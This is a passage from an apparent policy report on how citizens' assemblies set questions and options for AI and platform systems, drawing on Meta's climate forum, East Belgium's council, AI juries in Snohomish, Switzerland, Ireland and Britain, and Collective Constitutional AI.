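In the experiments, the AI systems were instructed to persuade, and participants typed alone with no one to argue the other side. Members of an assembly, by contrast, could discuss the answers with each other and ask a human expert. Organisers could require short, slow answers, which removed the AI systems' advantage in the experiment. They could also keep a public log of every exchange. If the assembly is about an AI company's own product, another supplier should provide the tool.

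### Safeguards against capture

Letting opposing parties choose witnesses takes some power away from the organisers. Oregon has used a version of this for citizens' panels that examine proposals before a public vote. Roberts and colleagues describe a 2014 panel on genetically engineered crops, which heard three advocates for the proposal and two against it. The supporters came from the official campaign, but organisers had to find the opponents. In some of Oregon's panels, the advocates also chose further witnesses.

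The for-and-against format works best when a question has two organised sides. All seven Scottish witnesses disliked it, and most thought it too simple for a complex issue. A question about a social media feed could set the company against its users, but advertisers, people who post for a living and people who avoid the platform would all want something different. Fairly chosen witnesses may also be unequally matched if a company can send a polished presentation and a volunteer group cannot.

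Roberts and colleagues think it is best in principle for members to identify their own witnesses. This can go wrong when members choose in a hurry, before they know what they need to learn, as happened in South Australia. In two other Australian projects, organisers or an oversight panel chose the first speakers and members chose the later ones. An assembly could combine this with guaranteed places for each side. Of eight witnesses, for instance, the company might choose two and its critics two, and members could choose the other four after the first hearing. All eight should get equal time.

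Publishing the evidence lets outsiders find mistakes and may encourage witnesses to be more careful. Two of the projects in Roberts and colleagues' comparison streamed their sessions live. Publication helps less with pressure inside small groups, where cameras might make members less frank. Independent observers can partly make up for this, and without them the public would probably not know about the change of experts in Belgium. Organisers should also publish successive drafts and record who proposed each change, since a final report does not show what a drafter has removed.

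Parallel panels come closest to a direct test of how much experts and organisers influence the result. The three Scottish juries answered the same question, but they shared an organiser and most of their witnesses, so any slant could have affected all three. A better test would have two organisers choose their own experts and facilitators for separate panels drawn from the same pool. Even then, only a large difference would be strong evidence of influence, because if 60% of the pool supports a rule, chance alone could put two panels of 40 as much as 21 percentage points apart. Support of 65% in one panel and 50% in the other could easily be due to chance, but 80% and 40% would give the commissioner good reason to examine what each organiser had done.

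## Who sets the question and the options

If two panels are asked the same biased question, giving each its own organisers and experts would not reveal the bias. For example, if a company asks both how it should label misleading posts, both will make recommendations about labels, and their results may agree closely. In *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*, Saintraint (2026) counts setting the remit among the decisions that shape every part of such a process. An assembly can set an AI system's objective only if its remit includes that objective.

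Agenda-setting means deciding what other people will decide. It includes choosing the topic, wording the question, and sometimes writing the list of answers on which members vote. The topic might be misleading posts instead of the feed's ranking formula. Asking "How should we label misleading posts?" assumes that labels are the right response, while asking "What should we do about misleading posts?" lets members consider others. If members must then vote on a short list of answers, they have less freedom than a broad question implies.

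Suppose a company asks 100 assembly members what to do about posts that provoke furious arguments. After a fair and thorough discussion, 55 want the company to stop rewarding posts for the comments they attract, 25 want warning labels, and 20 want no change. But the company lets them choose only between labels, deletion and no change. The 55 think deletion is too harsh and doing nothing too weak, so they vote for labels, which win by 80 to 20. The company's list changed the result, even though nobody lied to the members or pressured them and each of them voted sensibly.

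Leaving out the most popular option also made the assembly look more united. With the formula on the list, no option would have reached the 80% that some assemblies require. The company would have received a report showing that most members objected to its formula. Instead it can announce overwhelming support for labels, which were the first choice of only a quarter of members. A different voting rule would not help, because no rule can pick an option that isn't on the list.

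### Meta's climate pilot

The clearest real case about ranking is one Meta commissioned in 2022. According to Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance*, Meta hired the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a policy consultancy, to run three online assemblies between February and April. Meta's *Our Community Forum on Climate Misinformation* reports 257 participants from Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the United States. All were Facebook users, so the assemblies included no one who is affected by the platform but does not use it.

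The question was what approach Meta should take to climate content that may mislead or confuse people but makes no false claim that fact-checkers could debunk. Meta would not give examples to Platformer's journalist, who imagined a popular user asking in winter why it is cold if climate change is real. Members heard briefings on Meta's policies, climate misinformation and freedom of expression, and could question outside experts and Facebook employees. They then voted on four options that, according to Platformer, Facebook supplied.

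| Option | Effect on the ranking of these posts |
|---|---|
| Inform users, for example with a warning or an authoritative fact | None |
| Reduce the posts' spread, for example by downranking them or making them harder to share | Moves them down |
| Prohibit the posts | Removes them |
| Take no action | None |

BIT reported in a second post about the pilot that all three assemblies preferred informing users. Members generally opposed downranking because they believed it would reduce discussion of climate change. Americans disagreed strongly about which option was worst, with some objecting most to inaction and others to prohibition, but people across the political spectrum could accept warnings and links to more information. Some members also suggested refinements, including that Meta should act more firmly when users claim expertise, such as a PhD, without supporting the claim.

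Meta put one real ranking decision to the assemblies, whether it should move one category of posts down the feed, and members gave a reason for their answer. The options did not include changing what the feed optimises in general, for example by giving predicted comments less weight or informativeness more across the whole feed. This omission could have mattered, because the members' objection to downranking does not apply to such a change. Someone who dislikes singling out climate-sceptical posts could still want the feed to stop favouring posts that start arguments.

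BIT also acknowledged that the organisers had not told members how well each option was likely to work. Informing users is the natural choice if it works about as well as downranking, since it restricts nobody. But if, for example, a label cut the share of a post's readers who come away with a false belief from 30 in 100 to 28, while downranking halved the number of readers, some members might have accepted downranking and the small loss of discussion it would bring. A useful briefing would also have covered how reliably Facebook applied its labels. Platformer cites a finding from February 2022, the month the assemblies began, that Facebook had labelled only about half of the posts promoting articles from leading publishers of climate denial.

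Some members struggled to tell false claims from misleading content that contained nothing false. BIT points out that Facebook users face the same ambiguity, but it also affects what the members' votes mean. Meta already labelled posts that fact-checkers rated false and showed them to fewer people. A member who had such posts in mind and voted for only informing users was unknowingly asking for milder treatment than Meta already gave those posts.

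BIT's two accounts of the result are hard to reconcile. In September 2022 it wrote that the assemblies wanted "some action to curb the spread" of problematic climate content. A month later it reported that members generally opposed the option of reducing its spread. Anyone who read only the first account could reasonably have expected Meta to start downranking these posts.

### What became of the answer

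Meta told BIT that it had applied the lessons to several continuing projects. It was working with climate communication researchers, expanding its Climate Science Center and launching Climate Info Finder, a tool for adding links to trusted sources in comment threads. That November, Meta's *Our Approach to Climate Content* (2022) said the company did not think it should penalise misleading posts that made no false claim, and would inform people instead. The pilot's results had "helped inform" this approach.

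The policy matched the members' first choice, but it also matched what Facebook was already doing. The company had opened its climate information centre in September 2020 (Dunn, 2021, *Facebook puts more muscle into fighting misinformation around climate change*). By February 2021 it was starting to add informational labels to some posts, with a pilot in Britain (Facebook, 2021, *Connecting People With Credible Climate Change Information*). The members may simply have agreed with the policy. A vote for downranking would have been a better test of their influence, because Meta would have had to change course or explain why it had not.

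Some of these measures did not last. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States. ScienceAlert reported that the agreements would end that March and that fact-checking for users elsewhere would continue. In July, EU DisinfoLab (2025) found that the Climate Science Center and Climate Info Finder no longer appeared in Meta's public documentation, which it took as a possible sign of lower priority.

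The assemblies were asked about misleading posts that fact-checkers could not debunk, so the end of American fact-checking did not directly reverse their recommendation. But the question was based on the assumption that fact-checkers would deal separately with false posts, and members had chosen a mild remedy for misleading ones under that arrangement, which no longer existed in the United States. An assembly that controlled its own agenda could have taken up the question again.

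Meta chooses the topics of its forums, and says that a suitable topic is significant, involves difficult trade-offs and affects a whole area of governance instead of one product. The question of what its feeds should reward seems to meet all three criteria. Neither that question nor the end of fact-checking is a topic of the forums Meta lists from 2022 to 2025, the later of which covered harassment in virtual reality, chatbots and AI agents. Outsiders can use the published criteria to point out a missing topic, but only Meta can decide to add it.

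### Remits at other companies

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) compares the purpose, remit and outcome of projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. Press reports and the organisers' own documents show how differently companies can divide control of the agenda.

In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams testing democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow. The company supplied eight questions, including when an AI assistant may give medical, financial or legal advice. Teams could write their own questions, but only about how models behave, which excluded subjects such as how AI's economic benefits are distributed. OpenAI did not intend the results to be binding and said the answers mattered less than improving the process.

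Anthropic left more of the content to participants. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* reports that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, brought together about 1,000 people to draft principles for an AI constitution. The participants did not have to choose from a finished list of policies, but the organisers had already decided that the result would be a set of principles for a model.

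DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, funded a citizens' jury in 2018 but did not write its question. The RSA, the British charity that ran the jury, explains in *Democratising decisions about technology* that its research team wrote the question and agreed the scope with an advisory group. The question was "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?" The words "if any" let the 25 to 29 jurors reject such systems altogether. The jurors also raised questions of their own, including who profits from these systems and who sets the ethical standards.

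| Company | Who set the question | What participants could do |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Meta, with BIT | Choose among four options and suggest refinements |
| OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI or the funded team, within OpenAI's scope | Varied by team |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic and its partner | Draft principles |
| DeepMind, 2018 | The RSA | Set conditions for automated decisions, or reject them |

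The DeepMind jury could give the most radical answer, but it considered automated decisions in general, and no operator had to change a particular system. Meta's assemblies were much closer to an actual policy but had the shortest list of options. Data Justice Lab (2022) found a similar pattern across public participation on data and AI. Projects with a narrow focus often had the most direct impact, but this also gave the institutions running them considerable room to shape the agenda and steer how participants saw the issue.

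### Letting members change the question

The simplest remedy is to let members add options, for example by putting any proposal on the final ballot if a quarter of them support it. In the invented vote on arguments, the 55 members who wanted to change the formula could easily have added that option. Members can propose such a change only if they know the formula exists, so the briefing has to explain how the system works as well as the policies the company has in mind.

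Letting members rewrite the question gives them more power but takes more planning. Suppose an assembly on labels decides on its second day that the ranking formula is the real problem. The organisers have invited experts on labels, and nobody present can say what changing the formula would do. Members would do better to settle the question at the end of the first weekend, then break for several weeks while organisers find other speakers. The company would also have to promise beforehand to answer the question members choose. It could fairly object that it agreed to consider labels, not to redesign its product, but then it should publish the limits before the assembly starts so that everyone can see what it has excluded.

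Petitions would let people outside the assembly choose the topic. Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, with about 77,000 people, tried this in its permanent system of citizens' assemblies. A topic from the public originally needed 100 signatures. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) reports that few topics reached that number and that the region dropped the requirement. The same proportion of a platform's two billion users would be about 2.6 million people. Advertisers or a political campaign might collect that many signatures, but the minority harmed by rumours about crime probably could not.

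A public vote on topics has a similar weakness, and someone still has to write the list. In Aachen, Germany, residents choose the annual assembly's topic in an online survey, but from a list prepared in advance, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Permanent citizens' assembly in Aachen*. Petitions and online votes are therefore safer for suggesting topics than for making the final choice.

### East Belgium's standing council

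In East Belgium, citizens selected by lot make the final choice of topic. The region's parliament, which can pass laws on matters such as health and education, unanimously approved the system in February 2019. *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament* (Niessen and Reuchamps, 2020) describes the original design, in which a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people picks a topic and a new assembly of 25 to 50 people then meets to discuss it and write recommendations. The Council's members are former assembly members chosen by lot. They serve for 18 months, with a third of them replaced every six months, and decide by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority.

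The Council controls much of what organisers usually decide. It can set the assembly's size, length and budget, appoint the moderators, suggest experts and choose the committee that prepares the information. The parliament that receives the recommendations does not write the question. Under the original law the Council wrote it, although *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* says the assembly has that power.

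To choose the first topic, the Council invited suggestions from the public in September 2019, and residents could then support up to three of them on a website. The Council did not have to choose the suggestion with the most support. At the end of November it decided to ask how to improve conditions for employees and patients in health care, and the assembly began in February 2020.

Politicians kept some influence over the agenda. Each political group in parliament could suggest up to three topics a year, and so could the government. Each of the six groups also appointed one member of the first Council, because there were not yet enough former assembly members to fill it. The topic has to fall within the region's powers unless the Bureau, the parliament's steering body, allows the Council to go beyond them. Niessen and Reuchamps, who helped design the system, acknowledge that politicians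 and experts created it without the population asking for it or contributing to it.

After five years, the parliament took back some control. According to Velghe and colleagues, at least one of the Council's topics must now come from the Bureau, on which all the political groups sit. Pesch, of the local broadcaster BRF, reports that the Bureau can propose topics and that the Council will choose from three proposals. Parliament wanted advice on its coming priorities, and politicians may well be more willing to act on answers to their own questions. But three proposals from politicians are another list of options, and if none concerns the cost of housing, the Council cannot choose housing from it. Velghe and colleagues see possible benefits in the change but want observers to watch how much control parliament gains. They think citizens feel the process belongs to them mainly because the Council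 has power over the agenda and the follow-up.

A platform could copy East Belgium's arrangement, as Paris and several other cities have done in modified form. Each year a council of users and affected non-users, chosen by lot, could collect suggestions and choose the next assembly's topic, such as misleading posts, how much weight ranking gives to comments, or something the company would prefer to avoid. The most important rule would be the one limiting which topics the council can choose. In East Belgium the law defines the region's powers, so outsiders can check whether a topic falls within them, but a company could exclude its ranking formula by declaring it a trade secret. East Belgium's politicians also face pressure from voters they meet regularly, because the region is tiny and most of the politicians have another job. A company with users in every country has no equivalent pressure.

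### Do open questions produce vague answers?

An operator may object that a broad question will produce advice it cannot use, such as "make the feed healthier". East Belgium's early experience partly supports this. Velghe and colleagues report that parliament had trouble acting on recommendations because many already existed in some form or were too vague to become law. In response, the organisers encouraged members to explain their reasons more fully, so that politicians could pursue the idea even when they could not use the exact wording.

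A broad question can also hide disagreement. *Recursive Public*, by Chatham House, vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute, was one of the ten projects that OpenAI funded. It asked about 1,000 people to identify their priorities for governing AI and how they might approach collective decisions on specific issues. The specific issues matter because people who all want a healthier feed may still disagree about whether it should show fewer political posts. An assembly that stops at broad priorities may therefore report agreement that would not last once members had to choose between policies.

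East Belgium nevertheless shows that open questions can lead to specific measures. In its call for topics (*Themenaufruf*), the regional parliament, the Parlament der Deutschsprachigen Gemeinschaft, asks for a problem with several possible solutions and rules out yes-or-no questions. Under this system, parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, in full or in modified form. Seven of the health care assembly's 14 recommendations had an effect. One led to a scholarship for students in occupations short of staff, such as nursing, who must repay it if they later work in that occupation outside the region. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) describes an assembly that in 2022 proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools, and a later group that argued for a total ban, which took effect in 2025.

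The total of 41 is generous because it includes modified proposals and some that parliament only reflected in its decisions. The region also has officials who can turn an idea into a law. Even so, a repayable scholarship and a ban on phones are fairly specific proposals, and the members arrived at them without a list of options from parliament.

A company could begin with an open question and narrow it later. Members might spend the first weekend discussing what the feed should reward more or less, and conclude that starting arguments should no longer be the main reason it spreads a post. Over the following month, engineers and outside experts could work out four ways of doing this and estimate the effects of each. One option might halve the weight given to comments, with a forecast that time on the platform would fall by 5% and reports of abuse by a fifth. At the second weekend, members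 would vote on a list as short as Meta's, but they could check it against an aim they had already written down. If none of the four options would reduce the arguments, they could send the list back.

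## What assemblies on public-service AI have asked for

Assemblies on AI in public services have rarely chosen between detailed versions of one system. They have mostly written general recommendations. These are a problem for the fifth premise because engineers cannot turn a recommendation into an objective unless it specifies what a system should pursue.

Recommendations about AI fall roughly into five kinds. These invented examples concern the software that selects benefit claims for fraud checks.

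| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Catch as much fraud as possible |
| Weighting | Delay up to 20 honest claimants to catch one more false claim |
| Limit | Never let the software stop a payment by itself |
| Procedural safeguard | Tell claimants that software selected them |
| Spending or education | Train staff to use the software |

An objective includes goals, weightings and limits. A safeguard governs how people use, check or challenge a system, and usually doesn't change the objective. These categories overlap, so any count is rough. For example, a rule that a human must make the final decision limits the software but also sets a procedure for staff.

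### Rules for a county's own AI

Snohomish County, near Seattle, has more than 870,000 residents. Journalists had found that city employees in Washington state were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy, and two county councilmembers sponsored a resolution supporting an assembly on the subject. Civic Genius, part of the non-profit National Civic League, mailed 15,000 letters and recruited 40 people. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that 32 came on the first day and 29 stayed until the final vote in June 2026. The assembly met over three weekends before that vote.

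National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* says the assembly was asked how the county should use AI to make services more effective and efficient. That question covered many systems. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) mentions Microsoft's office assistant, cameras that read licence plates, and a tool that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers.

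New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that members considered more than 50 recommendations, and 35 reached the required 80% support. Press accounts describe ten of the 35, including seven safeguards. Under one, the county would tell residents at once, in plain language or with "an obvious banner", that they are dealing with an AI system. Under another, an employee would "manually verify the outcome and provide an avenue for appeal" when an algorithm's result harms a resident. The other five are regular audits, disclosure when staff use AI to answer emails, a published data safety plan, legal recourse after a data leak, and a "human oversight board" of technical experts, residents and county employees.

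Two of the ten recommendations are limits. One would require that humans always make the final decision. The other, the only recommendation to pass unanimously, would allow AI only where "the tool is the best solution" given the scale of the problem, accuracy and accountability. It does not specify how much weight each factor gets. The tenth is that the county should consider the effect on its budget and residents, which is at most a goal.

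The members came closest to a numerical objective on the second weekend. One group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, and others wanted a figure closer to 5%. KNKX does not report which figure, if either, reached the final list. A single error rate would have been a poor measure for some systems, because it counts all mistakes alike. If 50 of 1,000 benefit claims are false, software that catches all 50 but also flags 100 honest people has an error rate of 10%. Software that never flags anyone has an error rate of 5%, so it would pass even the stricter test while catching no fraud.

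A proposal that the county use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace "an entire department or position class" narrowly failed, with 79% of the vote. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of passing. The 11 people who had dropped out could easily have changed the result.

The county council had promised in advance to receive the recommendations formally, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. Assembly members were due to present them on 8 July, and *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported that the council recognised the assembly's work that month. Jared Mead, one of the two sponsors, had already said that the council probably could not adopt everything, but that he would be disappointed if his colleagues filed the recommendations away, according to *Citizens work together to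 come up with their county’s AI policies* (Sanford, 2026). By early December there was no clear public sign that the council had turned any of the recommendations into law.

### Proposals for a whole country

The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland had a broader subject, the role of AI in society. The AI Center at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses, received 734 completed questionnaires, and drew 40 members from the 177 people willing to attend (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Over four days in November 2025, members identified eight groups of issues, reduced them to five and drafted proposals on each.

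The report gives its total as 20 proposals, but its English version numbers only 19. Eleven of those are mainly for spending or education, including research funding, public awareness courses, retraining, and more money for sports clubs and theatre. Five are safeguards, such as a federal AI office, an independent audit body and a label that certifies human creation. Two are limits that protect authors' control over their work. The remaining proposal, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, fits none of the five kinds.

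Members also wrote ten "objectives", but these are tasks for the country, such as "Fight cybercrime" and "Adopt a national AI strategy". Like the Belgian panel on AI, they mainly addressed public policy. They came closest to instructing AI systems in the preamble, which sums up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master" and calls for limits on automated decision-making.

*Citizen's Assembly on AI*, on the EPFL AI Center's website, describes the proposals as centred on privacy, transparency and human control. This description fits the preamble better than the proposals themselves. None of the 19 proposals requires a human to approve an automated decision, and they mention data protection only as a subject for courses. They contain far fewer rules for AI systems than the summary suggests.

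The members' request for lasting research funding also needs careful reading, because they named EPFL, their host, as an example of who should get it. The head of the centre's team had given them the introductory talk and returned the next day. EPFL's role may not have influenced the request, since 57% of the people surveyed beforehand already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, and members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But an outside organiser would have made the request more convincing.

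In Ireland, a citizens' jury of 24 people considered AI in health care between September and December 2024. IPPOSI, which brings together patient organisations, scientists and industry, organised it. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* describes four of the jury's 25 recommendations in some detail, and all four are mainly safeguards. The jury wanted a regulator with power to license AI and impose penalties, a separate commissioner to handle complaints, strong laws against the misuse of health data, and contingency plans for when AI fails. It based these on the belief that AI should work alongside humans, "never replacing them".

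| Recommendations | Goal | Weighting | Limit | Safeguard | Spending or education | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snohomish (10 of 35) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Switzerland (19) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Ireland (4 of 25) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Journalists chose which American and Irish recommendations to describe, so the full texts may contain a few weightings. But the 33 recommendations counted here contain none, and the Swiss list is complete except for the missing number.

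### Accuracy or an explanation?

Two British juries had already produced something much closer to a weighting in February 2019. They considered the question "Should AI systems give an explanation, even if that results in less ..." A health research centre in Manchester and the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, funded the juries. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

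Each jury had 18 members and met for five days, one in Manchester and the other in Coventry. Organisers advertised for jurors, mostly on a job website, and selected 36 of the 451 applicants to match the population on characteristics such as age and education. They also tried to match the public's comfort with automated decisions. This method is weaker than drawing from random addresses because the applicants were looking for paid work.

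Jurors heard from expert witnesses and then considered four settings. In the health settings, AI would diagnose strokes or match donated kidneys to patients. In the others, it would shortlist job applicants or help to deal with offenders by assessing their risk of reoffending. In each setting, jurors discussed three systems in small groups and then voted anonymously:

- System A was less accurate than a human expert but could explain its decisions fully.
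- System B was as accurate as an expert and could give a partial explanation, by showing which factors mattered but not how.
- System C was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation.

The table gives the number of jurors, out of 36, who chose each system. The last column shows how many had said an explanation was very or fairly important for the person concerned.

| Setting | System A | System B | System C | Explanation important |
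|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

Jurors strongly preferred accuracy to explanation in health care, where a mistake could kill a patient or waste a kidney. One group compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". In recruitment, they doubted that there was always one best candidate, and thought rejected applicants could use an explanation to improve. Opinion was most divided on criminal justice. Many jurors wanted an explanation so that people could challenge biased decisions and offenders could learn what to change, while others thought a more accurate system would better protect the public.

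The last column shows why an operator learns more from a trade-off than from a list of values. On kidney matching, 13 jurors called an explanation important, but only three chose a system that offered one. If organisers had asked only about importance, a hospital might have concluded that over a third of jurors would object to system C. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of doctors preferred AI that could explain itself, but nobody had asked them to give up any accuracy in exchange.

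The differences between settings may partly reflect who gave evidence. In the health settings, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two, the witnesses were recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use such systems but not be subject to them. Hearing from an unsuccessful job applicant or a former prisoner might have changed some votes. The organisers had also set the accuracy levels to make the choices clear. Real systems don't always involve the trade-off, since a simple model can sometimes be as accurate as a complex one.

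The two juries voted alike except on recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose system B, while in Manchester the votes split evenly between the three systems, so only the Coventry vote would have given an employer a clear instruction. The juries had the same materials, witnesses and facilitators, so the difference probably came from the jurors and how they influenced one another.

### Why the others wrote safeguards

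The simplest explanation is that nobody asked the American, Swiss or Irish members for a weighting. No single weight could apply to both a licence plate camera and an email assistant, so a question about all of a county's AI tends to lead to rules that suit every system. Under the Swiss method, members were to address their proposals to "society" and "policymakers", and had no separate place for instructions to people who build or run AI. In Britain, organisers put four specific choices to the jurors, and nobody answered "don't know" when asked which system to use.

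Missing information probably contributed. Snohomish members saw a list of the county's AI tools, but county staff did not take part because the county executive wanted to protect the assembly's independence. Several members complained that they could not talk to the people they were writing rules for. Without someone to explain a tool's trade-offs and how the county had set it up, members had little chance of proposing a different balance.

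The voting rule may have removed weightings too. Almost everyone can support telling residents that they are talking to a machine, because the drawbacks are small and hard to see. A weighting makes people give something up, and they disagree about how much. If the British organisers had applied Snohomish's 80% threshold, the jurors would have recommended system C for strokes and kidneys, with 86% and 92% of the vote, but no system for recruitment or criminal justice. The proposed limit on replacing staff, which failed to pass, also had an obvious cost, since the county would have had to keep paying people whose work AI could do.

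Members may, however, prefer safeguards, and with good reason. A right to appeal still applies after the county replaces its software, while a weight may not. Safeguards also help the individual who suffers a mistake. Even if an assembly decides that catching one more false claim justifies delaying 20 honest people, each of the 20 still needs a way to complain. Al Hleileh, who spoke to the Snohomish assembly, recalls members asking who would be accountable for an algorithm's influence on a benefit or permit, and whether residents would know about it. His company supported Barrett and Greene's article, but his account fits what the members later recommended.

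The Swiss assembly is the best evidence for such a preference. Members chose their own issues and could have considered how a welfare office or hospital should balance competing goals, but they mostly asked for funding, training and new institutions. However, nobody had shown them a particular system and the trade-offs it would involve, so the fact that they didn't weight the goals doesn't mean they would have refused to.

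The debate in Snohomish over the 5% and 15% error rates suggests that concrete cases help. It came on the weekend when members acted out scenes, including one in which a caller having a heart attack struggles to make an AI operator understand. Members then started proposing numbers, although the remit had not asked for any.

The British juries differed from the other bodies in too many ways to show whether panels ask for safeguards because of their remit or because they prefer them. An organiser could test this by drawing two panels from the same pool and giving both the same briefing on one system, such as the fraud checks. One panel would answer a general question about how the agency should use the system. The other would also have to choose between versions that delay different numbers of claimants. If the first panel wrote only safeguards and the second chose a version without difficulty,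 the remit would be the likely cause. If many members of the second panel refused to choose and demanded an appeals process instead, that would be evidence of a real preference.

### What an agency could build

A benefits agency that adopted the Snohomish recommendations would tell claimants about its fraud-detection software, have an employee review every result that harms someone, offer an appeal and publish audits. But the recommendations would not help it decide whether to check the 1,000 most suspicious claims or the top 3,000, even though the larger number would make many more honest people wait.

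The assembly left open how much weight to give different errors, so whoever carries out the safeguards would probably decide. The audits are supposed to evaluate accuracy, reliability, efficiency and transparency, so someone must decide whether missing a false claim counts as much as wrongly delaying a payment. One member said the oversight board should classify systems by risk and plan the audits, so the board could end up making that decision. If its technical experts dominate, residents will have less say than the recommendations suggest.

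A hospital could use the Irish recommendations to plan for a failure, for example by keeping enough radiologists to read scans when its software breaks down. The recommendations do not cover how many healthy patients it should recall for further tests to find one more tumour. The jury called for a regulator, which could make that decision, but did not say which way the regulator should decide.

To carry out the Swiss proposals, a government could set up an office, pay for courses and write a law. Only authors' right to refuse the use of their work would directly change how developers build a system, because developers would have to leave those works out of its training data.

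The British votes are the easiest to apply. A hospital choosing between the three stroke systems would pick C. An employer would pick B, at least if it combined the two juries, but a fourth system would require a formula. Suppose systems A, B and C are right 75%, 85% and 95% of the time, and engineers score their explanations as 1, 0.5 and 0. They might then rate each system like this:

score = accuracy + *w* × explanation

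System C wins if *w* is below 0.2, and system A wins if it is above 0.2. System B can only tie, although most jurors chose it for recruitment. The formula can match their choice only if a partial explanation is worth more than half as much as a full one. If a partial explanation scores 0.7, system B wins for any *w* between about 0.14 and 0.33. Engineers can't work out the right score from the votes, so they would have to ask jurors more questions or choose it themselves.

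The regulator made less specific use of the results. van der Veer and colleagues report that the results informed guidance the regulator produced with the Alan Turing Institute, the British national institute for AI. The guidance advises organisations to be transparent and accountable, consider their context and reflect on the effects of their systems. That advice covers any organisation, including a benefits agency, but contains no weights. The agency could not take a weight from the juries either, because no juror voted on fraud checks. The jurors' reasons in the criminal justice setting suggest they would have wanted an explanation, because claimants also need to challenge decisions based on biased records. But they might have accepted less explanation if it meant far fewer honest people had their payments delayed.

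## Turning public judgements into a working system

A hospital can use a vote like the one on stroke diagnosis to choose among three finished systems. If no finished system does what members want, developers have to build one from the members' judgements. They can train a language model on principles that the public helped to write. They can have people rate a sample of items, such as news stories, and use the ratings to score the rest. Or they can build a model of each participant's preferences and let the models vote on every decision.

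None of the examples below is a full citizens' assembly. The participants joined online studies or were already involved in the service, and most gave their answers without spending days hearing evidence and discussing it as a group. The examples therefore show how well developers can turn a public judgement into a working system, whatever the quality of that judgement.

### How a model learns from a constitution

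Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on an AI constitution, using a method called Constitutional AI. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages. In the first, the model answers a request and revises its answer to fit part of the constitution, and developers then train it on the revised answers. In the second, the model produces pairs of answers, and an AI system uses the constitution to pick the better one in each pair. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, then makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. In the older method, human raters picked the better answers.

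Suppose one principle is "Choose the response that is most respectful", and a user asks whether their poem is any good. One answer praises everything, while the other politely points out three weak lines. The public supplied the word "respectful", but the AI system that compares the answers determines whether flattery or criticism counts as more respectful. It applies its interpretation in far more cases than an assembly could discuss.

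More specific principles leave less to interpretation. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, cites research in which a few general principles about the good of humanity produced a relatively harmless assistant, but specific principles gave finer control. An assembly that writes "be respectful" may therefore get a generally polite chatbot but have no say over the poem.

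### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried the method with principles from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that they recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. This may have left out a large part of the public, since only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023.

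Participants used a website that showed them short statements about how a chatbot should behave. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add statements of their own. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements as examples. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

From this point on, the researchers made most of the choices. They removed or rewrote statements that were duplicated, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a new constitution can't give a model the means to report anything. An assembly could have sent such a demand to the company as a separate recommendation.

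Next, software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other that did.

| | Agree in larger group | Agree in smaller group | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 98% | 60% | 85% | 0.59 |
| Statement 2 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

The two statements are almost equally popular, but statement 1 scores much lower because the smaller group is divided over it. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so statement 2 would have been included but statement 1 would not. The researchers, not the participants, chose the number 95, because they expected training to work more reliably with a constitution of familiar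 length.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly answers the objection, since the larger group could not get a statement adopted if the smaller group opposed it. But the method protects only minorities that the software identifies as a group. Twenty people who rely on screen readers would probably be spread across both groups, so their objections would hardly change either group's percentage.

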